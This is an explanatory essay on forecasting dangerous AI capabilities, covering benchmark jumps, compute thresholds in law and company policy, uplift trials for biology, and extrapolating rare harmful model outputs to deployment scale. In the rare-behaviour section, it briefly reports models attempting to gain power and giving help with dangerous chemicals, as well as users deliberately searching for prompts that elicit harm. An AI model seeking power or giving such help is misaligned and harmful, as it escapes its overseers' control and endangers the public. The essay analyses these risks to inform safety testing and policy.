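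One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Dangerous capabilities differ in how easily they can be checked. An attacker's program either breaks into the target or does not, so the trend on software tasks is probably a fair guide to cyberattack. Someone growing a virus may wait weeks to find out whether a step worked, so the trend is a weaker guide to that kind of work.

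### From 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment but frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

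The formula of Ho and colleagues can fit this jump but could not have predicted it. At 0.55 units a year, capability rises by 0.37 units in eight months. A score of 1 percent would then rise to 3 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 3, and to 71 percent on one with a slope of 15. Nobody could have known the slope in March, because all the models were on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

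A particular score can therefore jump even if the general trend does not speed up. A forecaster would face the same problem with any dangerous task that every current model fails. OpenAI avoided this in its coding forecast for GPT-4 by excluding problems that small models never solved, but someone who wants warning of a new danger cannot exclude such tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent when ARC Prize ran it on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Changing the software around the model added another 30 points without additional training. A safety test on a standard setup could underestimate, by a similar amount, what a determined user would get from the same model.

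### Who reaches the threshold

A dangerous capability poses a different problem when only three companies have it than when anyone can download it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* whether developers on a fixed budget will catch up with those whose spending grows exponentially. Cheaper hardware and better methods make effective compute grow exponentially for both groups, but it grows faster for the group that also increases its spending.

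Whether the gap between two developers eventually closes provably depends on the metric. If the metric has an upper limit, such as 100 percent on a test, the gap closes because both developers end up close to the limit. If the metric has no limit and grows smoothly, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. log(log C) grows extremely slowly, and time horizons grow much faster.

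The same model can look very different on the two kinds of metric. Suppose that a task takes n steps and that the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The longest task on which it succeeds half the time has

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

steps. In the table, both developers start with an error rate of 1 percent. In each period, the fixed-budget developer halves its error rate and the big spender divides its own by four.

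| Periods | Success on 100 steps, fixed budget | Success on 100 steps, big spender | Horizon, fixed budget | Horizon, big spender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 1 | 61% | 78% | 138 steps | 277 steps |
| 2 | 78% | 94% | 277 steps | 1,109 steps |
| 4 | 94% | 99.6% | 1,109 steps | about 17,700 steps |

After four periods, the two developers are nearly equal on the 100-step task, but the big spender's horizon is 16 times as long.

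Fogelson and colleagues think that some dangerous capabilities are like the 100-step task. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, most of the harm is already possible and further improvement adds little. If so, developers with small budgets will eventually build such models too, and limiting a rival's compute will only delay that rival. Other dangers don't level off in this way, because an attacker with a faster or more adaptable model may always have an advantage over a defender with a weaker one.

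Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which gives a rough idea of the delay. At that rate, a capability that first takes 5 × 10^26 FLOPs would take about 2 × 10^24 three years later. The estimate is very uncertain, since the three model families they used gave results ranging from almost no decline to a 50-fold one.

### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

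Models are capable of some dangerous behaviour that almost never appears in tests. If a developer tries 10,000 typical prompts and sees no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. Over a billion prompts, that rate would produce 300,000 harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from a small test to deployment. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model produces the harmful behaviour. This probability can be tiny and still be measurable, because a language model assigns a probability to any given text and researchers can calculate it without waiting for the text to appear. They then look at how the highest probability in the sample, p, grows with the number of prompts, n. In the tail, it approximately follows

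−ln p ∝ n^(−a)

so this too is a power law. Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The value of −ln p has fallen from 20.7 to 13.8, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase, the forecast is as follows.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
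|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.7 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 million | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

A tester with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a million prompts would probably include one that produces a dangerous behaviour within a few dozen attempts. Jones and colleagues found that forecasts of such rare behaviours held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The behaviours they studied included help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts by the model to gain power.

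This method has better theoretical support than extrapolating the trends over time. It relies on extreme value theory, which shows that the largest of many independent random numbers follows one of only three types of distribution, the same three Amir derived by renormalization. A forecaster therefore has some reason to expect a particular form for the tail before seeing it.

But the forecast only covers giving an existing model more prompts of the same kind. It does not extend to a larger model or a new kind of user. Someone who deliberately searches for a prompt that works may find one much sooner than the formula implies, because their prompts are not a random sample of ordinary traffic.

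### From benchmark scores to help in real hands

For weapons, the main question is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure this with an uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

The people without AI can still use search engines and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference, and 5 means people do five times as well with it.

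Experiments with people take months, and developers release newer models in the meantime. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose a regression that predicts U from public benchmark scores, with a separate set for each danger. For biology, they suggest combining graduate-level biology exams with a test of how well a model follows instructions. Developers would run a new human trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set level.

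They do not fit the regression to data, and their review of past studies shows why fitting it would be hard. The review includes the following ratios from Anthropic's experiments.

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | 1.5 | 2.5 | – |
| Reconstruct a virus | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.97 |

On Ho and colleagues' scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 2.22 and Opus 4 scores 2.26. On the virus task, a line through these two models has uplift rising by 0.5 over that gain of 0.04 units. Opus 4.5 came out six months after Opus 4, when the general trend would have added about 0.28 units, so the line predicts an uplift of more than 5, but the measured uplift was 1.97. A regression on many studies would be steadier, but few exist, and they differ in their tasks and scoring. Anthropic's earlier study of the planning task found a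 ratio of 2.1, although the later study found 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In the most worrying case, nobody can complete a task without AI but some people can with it, so U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning flag, but a regression fitted to ratios between 1 and 3 cannot predict one.

Most of these experiments also score written plans or answers, not work at a laboratory bench. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices. Access to mid-2025 models, which did very well on written biology tests, made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

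This result is evidence against a very large uplift from those models, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. If a trial of this size had two equal groups and 5 percent of people succeeded without AI, it would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, which is the standard that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. It would have only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a doubling. The models of December 2026 are also much stronger than those in the trial, and there is no established curve for extrapolating the result to them.

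### Thresholds in law and company policy

Lawmakers and companies have nevertheless had to set thresholds, some of which depend directly on extrapolation. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOPs and includes later fine-tuning in the total.

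Compute is easy to measure and a developer knows it before training starts, so it is a practical way to decide which models need closer attention. But as methods improve, models trained with the same compute become more capable, so a fixed threshold no longer marks the same level of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, while better methods add about 0.30 units a year at constant compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOPs is therefore about as capable as one trained with 10^26 some 16 months earlier. The 50-fold reduction in compute that Magic reported would have moved a model from well above the European threshold to well below it without changing its loss.

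Companies mostly define thresholds by capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research by the rate of progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses it when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might imminently meet this threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thinks it already has.

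A company also has to decide how often to test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better training methods, and at least every three months. The fourfold rule relies on each round of tests showing whether a model is within one such step of becoming dangerous.

A fourfold increase adds about 0.23 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, which makes the time horizon 2.4 times as long. At 0.55 units a year, this takes five months. That is a reasonable margin for a test with a gentle slope. But on a test with a slope of 15, as ARC-AGI-3 appears to have had, a single fourfold increase could raise the score from 1 percent to 25 percent. At 1.38 units a year, the increase would take only two months, so the three-month rule would come too late.

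The judgement is most difficult in biology. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as reaching the company's lower threshold, which covers help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel ones. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but he doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. A test can show that a model falls short today, but inferring that its successor will too requires assuming that progress between them is gradual.

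### Averages and tails

Aggregate trends have a fairly good record. The best models have improved along roughly exponential or linear paths for years, and most of the forecasts that failed underestimated progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people use the graph, but it quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

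Supporters of forecasting can also argue that abilities tend to rise together. Ruan and colleagues found a general factor in test scores, so a model that is far ahead on that factor is likely to be ahead in biology and hacking too. A warning can also be useful without being exact. If a government needs a year to prepare its laboratories and hospitals, it can act on a forecast of two years, give or take six months.

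The opposing view is that averages leave out what matters most. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A ten-point gain on a benchmark may be a small improvement in one part of the range and a transformative one in another. Scores can rank models, but they cannot show whether progress is speeding up or how far away a threshold is. This is a serious objection to the 1.1 units in the earlier example, though it matters less if the forecaster only extrapolates to a score already linked to a practical result.

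Averages also obscure how early the first dangerous ability could arrive. Suppose 20 dangerous abilities are on average 1.1 units away, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the average one arrives in two years. The nearest of the 20 will typically be about 0.54 units away and arrive in about one year. A forecaster who is right about the average trend would therefore give the first warning a year late.

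Trials measure how much a model helps the average participant, but the greatest risk may come from the most skilled or persistent of thousands of users. Fogelson and colleagues add that harm can rise even as the rate of misbehaviour falls. If the rate halves every year while the damage from each incident triples, expected harm grows by 50 percent a year.

The two sides disagree more about which decision the forecast should inform than about the data. A general trend is a reasonable basis for deciding when to have defences ready, but it can't reliably show that a particular model is safe, because one ability can improve faster than the average and tests may show no sign of it until it has arrived.

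Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They consider forecasting methods immature and advise governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, not to pick a date. They also want monitoring that can detect sudden changes, and plans that officials must reconsider when specific events occur, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks without help. Until METR added longer tasks in November 2026, its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, so they could not have shown clearly whether a model had reached that point.
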